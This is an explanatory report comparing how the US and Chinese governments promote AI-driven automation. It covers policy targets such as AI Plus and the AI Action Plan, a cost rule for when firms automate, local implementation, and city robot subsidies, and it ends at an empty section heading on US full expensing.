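# How the US and Chinese governments promote AI-driven automation, and what official approval changes

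## What it means for a government to promote automation

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people used to do. Private firms make most of the decisions to automate, but governments influence those decisions by taxing and subsidising equipment, paying for research, licensing products for sale and writing the rules on dismissing workers. Officials in both the US and China talk about leading the world in artificial intelligence (AI), but they often want different things. China's government has treated the spread of robots, and later of AI, as a national goal since 2015. The US government also backs AI, but it has mainly tried to keep American firms ahead in the technology and has mostly left buyers to decide how to use it.

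### Stronger models, wider use, fewer workers

A government that promotes AI may have any of at least three aims. It may want its firms to build stronger models, especially frontier models, the most capable at a given time. It may want diffusion, the spread of AI through firms and households. Or it may want machines to take over particular tasks from workers because labour is scarce or expensive.

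A government can succeed at developing powerful AI, spreading its use or automating work without achieving the other two. A laboratory can train a powerful model without releasing it. A hospital can buy AI software to read scans that nobody had time to read before, which spreads AI without taking anyone's work. A car plant can replace its welders with robots that contain no AI.

American companies spend far more than Chinese ones on the computing power behind frontier models. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in one year, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI firms, plans to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in the podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*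 (Brookings, 2026). He meant that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices but do not organise their policy around reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any cognitive task a person can.

The contrast is real but easy to overstate. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu, two Chinese model developers, have said that AGI is their mission. Hao Chen, a political economist at Harvard, rejects the idea that a country must choose between frontier progress and diffusion. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen calls frontier breakthroughs perhaps the most important upstream variable and expects the two kinds of progress to reinforce each other. Chen claims only that capability does not turn into use by itself. Tesla, for example, had a very advanced driving system but still needed years of work on factories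 and suppliers before it could mass-produce competitive cars.

Replacing workers is the aim that national documents state least openly. Chinese local governments were more open about it, and around 2014 many of them adopted a policy called "replacing labour with machines". But encouraging firms to automate does not give them the right to dismiss the workers they replace. CNAS's *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026) describes a Beijing company that replaced an employee named Liu with an automated system. Liu won in court, where judges held in 2025 that replacement by AI is not valid grounds for dismissal and that a firm must first try to renegotiate the contract, retrain the worker or find them another post.

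### Permission, endorsement, coordination

"State sanction" of automation here means official approval, not a penalty, and approval comes in degrees. A government permits an activity when it lets the activity go ahead. It endorses the activity when it publicly says it wants more of it. It coordinates the activity when it also arranges who will do what, where, and with whose money.

In China, a developer must register a generative AI service before offering it to the public. Lawfare reports that applicants must document where their training data came from, pass tests covering 31 listed safety risks, and file a plan for what happens when the model produces forbidden output. In the United States, a company can generally release a chatbot without a federal agency's permission, although particular uses, such as medical devices, need clearance.

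*National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a summer 2026 essay in American Affairs, points out that American data centres can wait years for permits and grid connections, while the Chinese state organises and subsidises the same construction. China would therefore seem more permissive than the United States in a comparison of construction alone, but more restrictive in a comparison of software rules alone.

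Both governments issued their clearest endorsements in the summer of 2025. In July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended federal actions. In August, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued AI Plus, which calls for AI adoption across six key areas to reach 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* shows that the State Council addressed the policy to provincial governments, ministries and agencies rather than firms. An endorsement of this kind does not itself provide funding, and its effect depends on what those bodies then do.

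The standard Chinese example of coordination is "Eastern Data, Western Computing". China's economic planning agency launched it in 2022 to send computing work from the crowded coast to western provinces with cheap power, through eight planned hubs and ten clusters of data centres. A start-up in Shanghai can train its model in Inner Mongolia because planners in Beijing arranged the link. The nearest American equivalent identified in the American Affairs essay was the Regional Innovation Engines programme under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, in which localities compete for federal grants to build up science and technology industries. The essay criticised the programme because Congress spread the money thinly to please many constituencies and there was little follow-through.

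### When a firm automates a task

Official approval changes output only if somebody buys and uses the machines. Economists usually treat that purchase as a comparison of costs, and a convenient version comes from a study of Chinese robot subsidies. Ma (2024), in *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?*, divides a firm's production into many tasks and ranks them by how large an advantage people have over machines in each. The firm then gives a task to the machine when

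(1 − τ)r + Φ < w/γ

The left side is the cost of the machine. Its yearly rental cost is r, and τ is the share of that cost the government pays. Φ is the firm's financing cost, which is high for a firm that cannot easily borrow. Ma treats Φ as a limit on the use of capital, not as money spent, so it works like a surcharge that differs from firm to firm. The right side is the cost of having people produce the same output, which is the wage w divided by γ, the worker's productivity in that task relative to the machine's.

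Suppose, in a made-up example, that a worker earns 60,000 yuan a year and produces half as much as a machine, so γ is 0.5. Matching the machine's output with labour then costs 120,000 yuan. The machine rents for 110,000. Firm A has good credit and a Φ of 20,000, and firm B has poor credit and a Φ of 60,000. Without help neither firm automates, because the machine costs A 130,000 and B 170,000. If the city pays 20 percent of the rent, A's cost drops to 108,000 and A automates, but B's cost drops only to 148,000 and B keeps its workers. If engineers later improve the machine so that γ falls to 0.4, the labour cost of the same output rises to 150,000 and B automates too, with no further change in policy.

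The general result is that a uniform subsidy moves firms with easy access to capital more than it moves the others. If J is the share of tasks that a firm gives to machines, Ma's formula for the response to the subsidy is

∂J/∂τ = (γ/γ′) × r / ((1 − τ)r + Φ)

where γ′ measures how quickly the workers' advantage grows from one task to the next. Φ appears only at the bottom of the fraction, so a larger Φ means a weaker response.

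How reliable this argument is depends on how the model treats the financing cost. Dan Su (2025), in *Discussion of "How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?"*, commented on a later version that Ma wrote with Yuxiao Hu and asked what the financing cost represents when a firm finances a machine. It might be added to the price, as in the formula above, or it might multiply the price that remains after the subsidy, giving (1 + Φ)(1 − τ)r, with Φ now a percentage. In the example, the subsidy cuts A's cost by 17 percent and B's by 13 percent in the additive version. In the multiplicative version, a 20 percent subsidy cuts both by 20 percent, which removes most of the reason to expect firms to respond differently.

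There is less doubt that firms respond to the price of machines. *The Future of Labor* (2021), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, used differences in Chinese automation subsidies across regions and industries to estimate how readily firms that automate replace labour with machines. Its preferred estimate is an elasticity of 3.8, which means that when machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, these firms raise their ratio of machines to labour by about 3.8 percent, a strong response.

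Most of the policies that governments use act on one term of the rule or another:

| Term | Policies that favour the machine | Policies that favour the worker |
|---|---|---|
| τ, the subsidy rate | Chinese city subsidies for buying robots; in the US, expensing (deducting the whole price from taxable profit in the year of purchase), which works like a small subsidy | Withdrawing either |
| r, the machine's yearly cost | Grants to makers of robots and chips; vouchers for computing time | Tariffs on imported machinery; for Chinese buyers, US export controls on chips |
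| Φ, the financing cost | State loans, loan guarantees, state investment funds | Tighter credit |
| w, the wage | Payroll taxes, higher minimum wages | Wage subsidies |
| γ, the worker's relative productivity | Public research on robots and AI | Training that makes people better at the task itself |

The rule has no term for permission, because a firm can compare the cost of a machine only if someone is allowed to sell it. It has no term for dismissal law either. A ruling like the one in Liu's case makes it more expensive to replace someone who already holds a job, but adds no cost when a firm automates a job after its holder retires or one that it never filled. So a country can protect its current workers and still automate quickly.

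### From Made in China 2025 to the plans of summer 2025

Two Chinese policy documents from 2015 set the pattern for later ones. Made in China 2025 was a plan to move manufacturing from cheap mass production to advanced industries. Robots were central to it, and it aimed to make 100,000 industrial robots under Chinese brands. Beijing set the direction, and city governments designed and paid for most of the subsidies that followed. Internet Plus was the first national policy to mention AI. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan traces the form of AI Plus, which joins a technology to sectors such as manufacturing or health care, back to Internet Plus.

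China's emphasis has shifted towards diffusion since the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, whose best-known goal was about invention: China was to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Official support has also varied. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides the years since 2017 into a period of light regulation and heavy investment, a crackdown on technology companies from 2020, a loosening from late 2022 to revive growth, and a fourth period that began when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its breakthrough model in early 2025.

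In 2022, the CHIPS and Science Act set aside $39 billion to help companies build and equip chip factories in the United States, and added a tax credit for the same purpose. That October, the US government also restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Both measures concerned the supply of computing hardware, and neither paid ordinary manufacturers to install robots or use AI systems.

By the summer of 2025, each government had a general plan for AI. China was already using the slogan "AI+" officially in 2024, and its AI Plus plan of August 2025 added targets and dates. That plan came out only weeks after the American one, but it mentions neither the United States nor competition, while American officials often speak of a race. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, said on the Brookings podcast that the race is more a justification American officials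 give afterwards than the motive for most policy.

### Rival accounts of the difference

One view is that the two countries differ in kind. In a working paper of April 2026, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire call China's strategy "diffusion-forward" and its government an "investor-state". More than 2,000 state-backed government guidance funds buy stakes in firms in favoured industries such as chips and robots, and local officials turn central targets into local orders. The American Affairs essay puts more weight on rivalry between provinces and cities. Local governments compete by offering vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of computing time, and the essay finds no mechanism that would make US states compete in this way. Chen also thinks the United States lacks the institutions that the investor-state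 needs.

These authors make a good case that the government machinery is different. That alone does not show that it produces more automation, and some of their evidence points to waste. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked local officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

Another possibility is that the two governments' approaches are converging because Washington has been taking up industrial policy, meaning government action to enlarge chosen industries. The main evidence is the CHIPS Act. In August 2025 the federal government also agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, paid for largely out of CHIPS Act grants, which is hard to distinguish from what a guidance fund does. But investing in a chipmaker does little to help a furniture factory in Ohio buy a robot. Convergence in automation policy would require federal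 money or targets directed at the users of AI, and those are much scarcer.

The last account gives governments a smaller part, because firms adopt what is profitable and official enthusiasm changes little. Its most useful evidence comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. *China's AI Implementation Gap* reports that in 2018 Chinese firms used cloud computing at less than half the American rate of over 85 percent, although the Chinese government had subsidised the industry. In a 2026 interview with the Swiss bank UBS, Ding added that Chinese companies are less willing than American ones to pay for AI models. The internet boom of the 2010s also fits this account, because China's technology giants already wanted to build what Beijing wanted built, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes in a separate paper on AI Plus. Financial constraints support the account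 too. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, observes that local governments short of cash are joining the AI Plus campaign while many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit.

The strong form of this account cannot be right, because subsidies help determine whether a machine is profitable. The claim has to be that wages, the mix of industries and the quality of the machines move the two sides of the rule much further than τ or Φ does. The account also assumes that the buyer cares about profit. A manager at a state-owned company whose promotion depends on meeting an AI target might buy an unprofitable system. If many do, China will have more machines than the rule predicts, and less output than that many machines would normally produce.

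Ding does think policy matters. Ding blames China's slow uptake of the cloud partly on the state's censorship and data rules, and counts a shortage of skilled AI workers among the reasons AI spreads slowly there. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding also calls for an American national strategy for diffusion.

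## How official goals reach local officials and firms

A national goal for AI changes a factory or hospital only if local officials or managers act on it. In China, the State Council passes a goal down to ministries, provinces, cities and counties, and officials at each level depend on the level above for their careers. In the United States, a president can direct federal agencies to pursue a goal but cannot order state governors or company managers to do so, because they do not work for the president.

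### The wording of the 70 percent target

The formal text of AI Plus is the *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), which the State Council adopted on 21 August 2025 and published five days later. "Opinions" are government documents that give lower offices a direction and leave them to work out the details. Under this one, China is to achieve "broad and deep integration" of AI with six fields by 2027 (science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation). The text sets no number for that integration, although people often summarise the target as 70 percent AI adoption in the six fields. The 70 percent target for 2027 is for the penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices" and intelligent agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. That rate is to pass 90 percent by 2030.

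The State Council's examples of "smart terminal devices" include AI phones and computers, internet-connected cars, home appliances, wearables and robots. It did not say what the rate is a percentage of. It could be the share of people who own such a device, the share of firms that use one, or the share of devices on sale that qualify. In a hypothetical city with 1,000 factories, managers might carry AI phones in 700 and AI agents might schedule the production line in 50. The city's rate would be 70 percent or 5 percent, depending on what its statisticians count.

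The United States Studies Centre in Sydney found no guidance on how to measure penetration. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *China's New AI Plan*, called the targets more symbolic than rigorous. Both still expected the targets to matter, because officials across the country would hurry to launch AI projects. The Made in China 2025 robot target was easier to check, since anyone with access to the sales records could see whether Chinese brands had made 100,000 robots.

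The target also has a modest rank in China's planning system. The National People's Congress, China's parliament, approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026 (Harris 2026, *Plenums and Plans in China*). In EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the plan commits the government to "fully implement" AI Plus and covers the six fields again, with proposals such as using robots where labour is scarce or conditions are dangerous. But none of the plan's 20 main indicators measures the use of AI. The closest is the share of GDP from the core industries of the digital economy, which is to rise from 10.5 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030. That share mostly reflects the output of firms that make digital goods and services, so a furniture factory that began to use AI would barely affect it.

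Chinese planners label each indicator either binding or anticipatory. Eight of the 20 are binding, covering schooling, carbon and pollution, forests, grain and energy. The plan requires the government to divide up the binding indicators and assign responsibility for each part. For industrial development, the government promises only favourable policies, institutions and laws, so a governor can formally miss a target on air quality but not on AI.

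Each province submits its development plan to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency that also coordinates AI Plus. The NDRC checks that the plan fits the national one. Provinces must make their arrangements "practical, assessable, and detailed" and report on progress to the Party's Central Committee. A province could meet these requirements by listing many AI projects, even if its firms changed little about how they work.

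### From ministries to provinces

Ministries turned the vague rate into things that officials can count. In January 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other bodies published the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). By 2027 they want:

- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
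- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical application scenarios, meaning worked examples of AI in a particular job such as inspecting welds
- 1,000 benchmark enterprises for others to copy

The ministries still had no way to measure how much manufacturers were using AI, and the same document promises to set up metrics for that later. MIIT's September plan for the software industry also sets numerical targets. It aims to bring AI coding tools to more than 20,000 major software companies by 2028 and to create 100 benchmark applications of agents, according to Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026).

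One of the eight bodies, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, matters more than its place on the list suggests because it acts for the state as owner of the largest state companies. The document "encourages" those companies to pioneer AI, provide places to try it on a large scale, and develop industrial agents. A private manufacturer can ignore this encouragement, but it is harder for the head of a central state-owned company to do so, because it comes from the company's owner and the State Council or the Party decides who gets the job.

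Provinces and cities then wrote their own versions, and some set higher targets. The Chongqing government's AI Plus action plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), issued in December 2025, set targets of more than 70 percent by 2026 and more than 80 percent by 2027. Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, chose 75 percent by the end of 2027 but only for key industries, according to China Services Info's *Zhejiang to expand real world uses of new technologies*. Another Zhejiang plan, described in the Hangzhou government's *Zhejiang to advance AI terminal industry* (2026), has a target of 70 percent for AI devices among larger industrial firms. Jiangsu and the city of Guangzhou repeated the national target of 90 percent by 2030, according to China Daily's *China's Jiangsu unveils AI action plan to boost smart economy* (2026) and GMT8 Press' *By 2030, the penetration rate of new generation smart terminals*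 (2026), respectively.

| Government | Target | What the rate covers |
|---|---|---|
| China's State Council | Over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | Smart devices and agents, with no denominator |
| Chongqing government | Over 70% by 2026, over 80% by 2027 | The same wording |
| Zhejiang, in China Services Info | Over 75% by the end of 2027 | Smart devices and company agents in key industries |
| Jiangsu, in China Daily | 90% by 2030 | Smart devices |
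| Guangzhou, in GMT8 Press | Over 90% by 2030 | Smart devices, agents and other applications |

Targets for the number of projects grew faster than percentage targets. The Jiangsu government's June 2026 manufacturing plan, described in *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for "Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing"* (2026), aims for about 100 high-level agents and about 100 high-quality datasets by 2027. That is a tenth of the national goal for agents and all of the national goal for datasets. The Digital China Summit (2026), an official technology conference, counted 27 provinces that have made high-quality datasets a priority for the next five years. If each of them matched Jiangsu, China would have 2,700 datasets, 27 times the number the ministries asked for. Either the national goal was very low or provincial officials will count datasets that MIIT would not. Xi Jinping had complained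 about duplication the previous July, and MIIT had tried to prevent it by telling officials to steer firms away from "rat race" competition.

### What an official gains from a visible result

Chongqing promised more than Beijing asked for, though it had no obligation to. One explanation is how the Communist Party fills posts. The Party committee at each level chooses the leading officials one level down, so a province's committee picks the leaders of its cities. A mayor competes with other mayors in the province for a few higher posts and usually moves on within several years, which favours results that a superior can see quickly. A mayor can open a demonstration factory, show it to visitors and include it in a report within a year. Raising the productivity of the city's ordinary factories takes longer, and the mayor's contribution is harder to prove.

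Researchers disagree about how much economic results affect officials' promotions. *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou, 2005) found that faster economic growth made promotion more likely for provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu, 2012) found no evidence that growth raised the Party rank of Central Committee members. Education, revenue collection and ties to top leaders mattered more. *Does Performance Matter?* (Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan, 2018) offers a way to reconcile these findings, since it found that economic performance weighed more in promotions at lower levels of government. If so, results should count most in cities and counties, where most AI Plus projects happen.

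All three studies concern economic performance, for which superiors can compare official statistics. For AI, a mayor can influence both the result and how it is counted. In the Five-Year Plan, China's leaders promise to keep fighting "formalism", the Party's term for work that officials do for show, and to assess officials more precisely. According to ChinaTalk, ambitious officials study documents like AI Plus closely to work out which local policies Beijing will favour. The newsletter adds that campaigns like AI Plus have produced disasters as well as successes, and its latest example of a disaster is Zero Covid.

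### An executive order and 90 recommendations

The American goal closest to AI Plus is faster adoption of AI. It goes back to Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025. The order made it federal policy to strengthen American dominance in AI and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The White House science office, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and the national security adviser led the work, according to ChinaTalk. The AI Action Plan came out on 23 July and recommended more than 90 actions for federal agencies.

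The American plan sets no target for the share of firms that should use AI. It calls on industry to adopt a "try-first" culture, and much of its advice on adoption concerns obstacles. Just Security points to its proposals to remove barriers in regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance. The plan proposes that regulators like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices, support test sites where companies can try out AI tools and share the results. It also proposes that the federal standards agency measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. ChinaTalk found the American plan much more detailed than the Chinese one about which administrative steps to take, and the public can check whether some of these steps, such as opening a test site, have happened.

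An agency still has to decide to act on a recommendation, and it needs legal authority, money from Congress, and staff who will carry it out. ChinaTalk expected long negotiations with officials who do not share the White House's views. Firms or states that object can also go to court. Angela Zhang (2025) argues in *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom* that judicial review and several levels of government are a strength because they let Americans try out different rules and correct mistakes. She considers China's centralised system friendlier to business but more volatile.

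An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, and it can tell agencies how to use powers they already have. In April 2025, for example, the White House budget office followed up Trump's order by telling agencies to appoint chief AI officers and write strategies for using AI. An order can reach private companies in two ways. The first is through contracts, since the government can choose what it buys. On the day the plan came out, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet certain standards of accuracy and political neutrality. The second is through laws that already give the president power over companies. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government.

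An executive order cannot make a private company do anything unless a contract or a law backs it. The Supreme Court largely settled this in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A president could not, by order alone, make a furniture company buy robots or pay for them with money that Congress had not approved. Orders are also easy to undo, as Trump showed when he revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office.

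States have even more freedom than companies. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the federal government cannot compel state officials to carry out a federal programme. Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state regulation of AI. The Action Plan therefore recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary funds. In August 2025, shortly after the plan appeared, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, so a company could not offer a therapy chatbot there even with the White House's full support. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

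### How a goal works without an order

The Chinese text does not order private firms to do anything either. Where the State Council mentions companies, it mostly uses verbs like "encourage" and "support". Companies respond because the goal helps them predict what the government will do, mainly where public money is likely to go and which activities officials will protect.

Under the purchasing rule from the previous section, a firm may automate because it expects a subsidy, even if none has been announced. Without a subsidy, firm A's machine cost 130,000 yuan a year and the equivalent labour cost 120,000, so A kept its workers. A subsidy of 20 percent of the rent would save A 22,000 yuan. Suppose the city has announced no subsidy, but A's manager reads its AI Plus plan and thinks there is a 60 percent chance of one. The expected saving is 13,200 yuan, which lowers the machine's expected cost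 to 116,800, so A automates. Any probability above about 45 percent would lead to the same decision.

The example assumes that the city will later subsidise machines that firms have already bought. If it will pay only for new ones, A is better off waiting, and the announcement delays automation. Chinese policy gives firms some reasons not to wait. MIIT plans to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises, and a firm that already has a working system is easier to select. The Five-Year Plan also gives the projects it names priority in central government spending, and the major ones get faster approval and guaranteed land. A company that wants its project on a local list has to propose it before the list closes.

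Protection matters because the state has cracked down on technology companies before, starting in 2020. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that after DeepSeek's success, China's leaders invited leading AI developers to high-level Party meetings and encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk interprets the passages on consumer products in AI Plus as a sign to entrepreneurs that a new crackdown is unlikely soon. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who took part in the drafting, said the drafters agreed that a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk. The State Council also promised a system of "fault tolerance" for AI applications. This could matter a great deal to managers of state companies, who might otherwise fear being blamed for an expensive failure.

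American firms also look for signals in government plans, but the Action Plan is more useful to sellers of AI in regulated industries than to most buyers. A developer of diagnostic software gains if the FDA makes testing easier. The furniture factory in Ohio faces few rules about AI, so removing rules does little for it, and the plan gives its owner no reason to expect help paying for a robot. Four-year presidential terms weaken the signal further, because a president with other priorities may take office before an investment in automation pays off.

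### New projects and old ones under new names

Most of this activity may be relabelling, since officials and firms need to show progress on AI Plus and the easiest way is to rename something they already have. AI Plus grew out of Internet Plus. Experts cited by Geopolitechs say that Internet Plus connected things, while AI Plus adds the ability to understand and create. A factory that put sensors on its machines in 2016 could move from Internet Plus to AI Plus by adding some software.

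Official statistics do little to reduce this suspicion. In August 2026, Xinhua's *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인* (2026), a report by the state news agency's Korean service, put the share of manufacturers using AI at over 30 percent, counting only those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan. By December, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported an NDRC figure of over 80 percent for the "overall penetration rate of AI in China's key industries". Chinese factories did not go from 30 to 80 percent in about three months, so the two figures must measure different things. The NDRC might count an industry or a business process as penetrated when only some firms use AI in it. Its figure is already above the 70 percent that the State Council wanted by 2027, which shows that a target of this kind does little to constrain anyone who can choose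 the definition.

China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that at a press conference in November, an NDRC official cited more than 10,000 "advanced-level" smart factories as part of AI's progress. The ranking of smart factories, which MIIT spoke of "deepening" in January, is older than AI Plus. Many of these factories probably use AI, since the official mentioned quality inspection, production monitoring and fault diagnosis, but the total does not separate systems installed because of AI Plus from those that firms already had.

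Zhejiang's plan calls for 150 new scenarios each year and expects them to bring in more than 300 billion yuan of investment, which would be hard to reach with renamed projects alone. Renaming an old project can also change it if the new name brings money, computing time or more patience from regulators. Still, Zhu Keli, who heads the China Institute of New Economy, told Xinhua that many AI applications had until recently remained at the stage of sample projects. Zhu also warned schools, hospitals and public offices against following the trend and putting concepts before results. Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, told China Daily that the main obstacles to large-scale use in manufacturing are strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production settings, and cost. Slogans do not remove these obstacles, so demonstration projects will probably spread well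 ahead of ordinary use.

The US government also relabels existing programmes. The Action Plan's main offer to researchers and start-ups that lack computing power comes through the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, under Biden.

### Local governments in the two countries

*AI Policy Models in China and the United States*, a paper by Lin Zhu, Wilson Wong, Alfred M. Wu and Minqiang Zhu summarised by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026), compares national AI policy with that of eight regions, using 200 official documents from 2016 to July 2024. Four of the regions were leading centres of AI (California, Virginia, Beijing and Guangdong) and four were less developed (Montana, South Dakota, Qinghai and Ningxia). The comparison helps test whether China's hierarchy shapes local policy as strongly as its documents suggest.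 If it does, the policies of Chinese provinces should resemble one another and differ from those of American states.

The researchers read the documents and recorded the goals, strategies and actors in each. They also used a computer to find recurring terms and terms that appear together, such as "government", "university" and "industry". A document that often uses those three words together probably describes a policy built on partnerships. The two methods gave consistent results.

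The US federal government funded risky research, issued voluntary guidance and let companies and universities lead, while China's central government issued directives, built research centres and testing zones, and steered companies towards its priorities. Local policies were far more alike. California and Guangdong both tried to attract talent and capital and build ties between universities and firms, while Montana and Qinghai both wrote modest, general and cautious policies. The study concluded that wealth and technological capacity matter more than the political system. It also found that Chinese local governments have more discretion than people assume, and that many US states choose to adapt federal frameworks that do not bind them.

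The provincial plans of 2026 partly fit this finding. By the Digital China Summit's count, only nine provinces, including Guangdong, Jiangsu and Anhui, support the development of general-purpose models, which takes money and expertise that a province like Qinghai does not have. But 27 provinces back datasets, and several governments at different income levels have copied the State Council's percentages. Resources seem to determine how ambitious a province can be, while Beijing still strongly influences the wording and numbers in the plans.

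The study's documents end in July 2024, a year before AI Plus and the Action Plan, so it cannot show whether either one brought local policy back closer to national policy. It also compares only what governments write, so two governments that both promise to help small firms use AI look alike even if only one of them pays for it. The study therefore doesn't rule out the American Affairs essay's account, in which Chinese cities compete by offering computing vouchers and US states do not.

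## Subsidies and tax breaks for buying machines

Managers can predict public support for factory equipment more easily than they can predict whether money will follow a city's AI plan. Chinese cities have paid part of the price of robots since 2014, and Congress has let American firms deduct the cost of equipment ahead of schedule for most of the time since 2002. Both policies lower the cost of the machine in the purchasing rule from the first section. A Chinese firm has to ask an official for the money, while an American firm claims a deduction on its tax return.

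### How a factory in Guangzhou claims its money

Guangzhou, the capital of the major manufacturing province of Guangdong, subsidizes firms that buy new machines. The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市工业和信息化局关于组织2026年省市专项资金（企业技术改造）项目入选项目库的通知*, a call for applications issued in May 2025, sets the rules for one round of payments. Any industrial firm that operates and pays tax in the city can apply, whether private, state-owned or foreign. It must have filed its upgrading project with the industry authorities before buying the machines, finished the project during 2024, and spent at least 5 million yuan (about $740,000) on new production equipment. The city and the province together pay up to 20 percent of the pre-tax price, with a limit of 30 million yuan per project.

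Suppose a parts maker files a plan in early 2023 to put robots on its welding line, spends 10 million yuan on them and finishes in mid-2024. In May 2025 it applies online, submitting contracts, invoices, bank receipts, photographs of the machines and their nameplates, and an accounting firm's audit of the project. District officials check the file and pass it to the city with a recommendation. To prevent fraudulent claims, they are held responsible for the projects they recommend. If the application succeeds, the parts maker gets at most 2 million yuan from the 2026 budget, about two years after the robots started work.

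The firm could not have known the exact sum when it ordered the robots. The bureau sets the rate according to its budget and the applications it receives, and warns that a place on the project list does not guarantee payment. The firm also had to pay for everything up front. Guangzhou refunds up to 30 percent of the interest on a project loan for up to three years, and a firm can claim this on top of the equipment subsidy, but the refund does not help firms that cannot get a bank loan.

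The scheme can also cover equipment other than robots, such as a new furnace or lathe, provided the project fits national and provincial industrial policy. It does not cover second-hand machines, installation or management software.

### Rates in other cities

Ma searched a database of Chinese laws and regulations and found 244 city policies between 2014 and 2023 that paid firms to buy or lease robots. Two cities had such a policy in 2014, and 93 had one by 2023, nearly a third of all cities. The subsidies typically covered 5 to 30 percent of the cost and averaged about 17.5 percent, or about $7,000 on a robot at the average price Ma gives, $40,000.

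Guangzhou's minimum purchase is unusual by this count, as about 85 percent of the policies set no condition on the applicant's size or qualifications. Policies favouring local robots were much more common. Some 43 percent paid only for robots made locally, and another 28 percent paid more for them. A mayor who subsidises a local factory's purchase of a locally made robot helps two firms, and both add to the city's output figures.

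Local subsidies differ in what they cover and who receives them. Shanghai offered subsidies of up to 10 percent for equipment upgrades in 2025 (Shanghai Municipal Development and Reform Commission, *Shanghai offers up to 10% subsidy for technical upgrades*, 2025). Baiyun District in Guangzhou pays companies that sell robots up to 20 percent of their sales (Baiyun District, Guangzhou, *Baiyun district earmarks 10m yuan for robotics sector*, 2026). If the district spent its whole 10 million yuan this way at the full rate, it would cover 50 million yuan of sales, about 0.4 percent of the 13 billion yuan of robotics output it expects by 2027.

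Huainan, a coal-mining city in the inland province of Anhui, has one of the more generous offers on paper, set out in the Huainan Municipal Government's *淮南市推动智能机器人产业发展若干措施（2026—2028年）* (2025). Its highest rates are for robot makers that upgrade their own production lines. They get 20 percent of the first 20 million yuan they spend on equipment and 30 percent of anything above that, so a 30 million yuan line would receive 7 million. Robot buyers get an award based on how much they buy in a year, up to 1 million yuan from the city on top of provincial money. The city government pays half of all this and its counties and industrial parks pay the rest, so the offer also depends on their budgets.

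Budgets probably explain much of the variation between cities. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Rise of Robots in China*, listed local finances, the mix of industries and the priorities of local leaders as reasons for it. Ma's statistics support the first two. Cities with more tax revenue and more large manufacturers were more likely to introduce a robot subsidy, but cities with higher wages were not, which suggests that expensive labour was not the main reason for the subsidies.

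At least one early scheme set out to replace workers. In 2014, Dongguan, a factory city next to Guangzhou, began paying firms for the "replacement of workers with robots". According to a *People's Daily* article quoted by Cheng and colleagues, 1,262 firms had applied by the end of 2015, with investments of more than 10 billion yuan and a reduction of 71,000 jobs. That is about 56 jobs per firm and 140,000 yuan of investment per job. The deputy mayor added that over three quarters of the firms had kept or increased their total staff, which is possible if they moved the affected workers to other posts.

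### Full expensing in the United States

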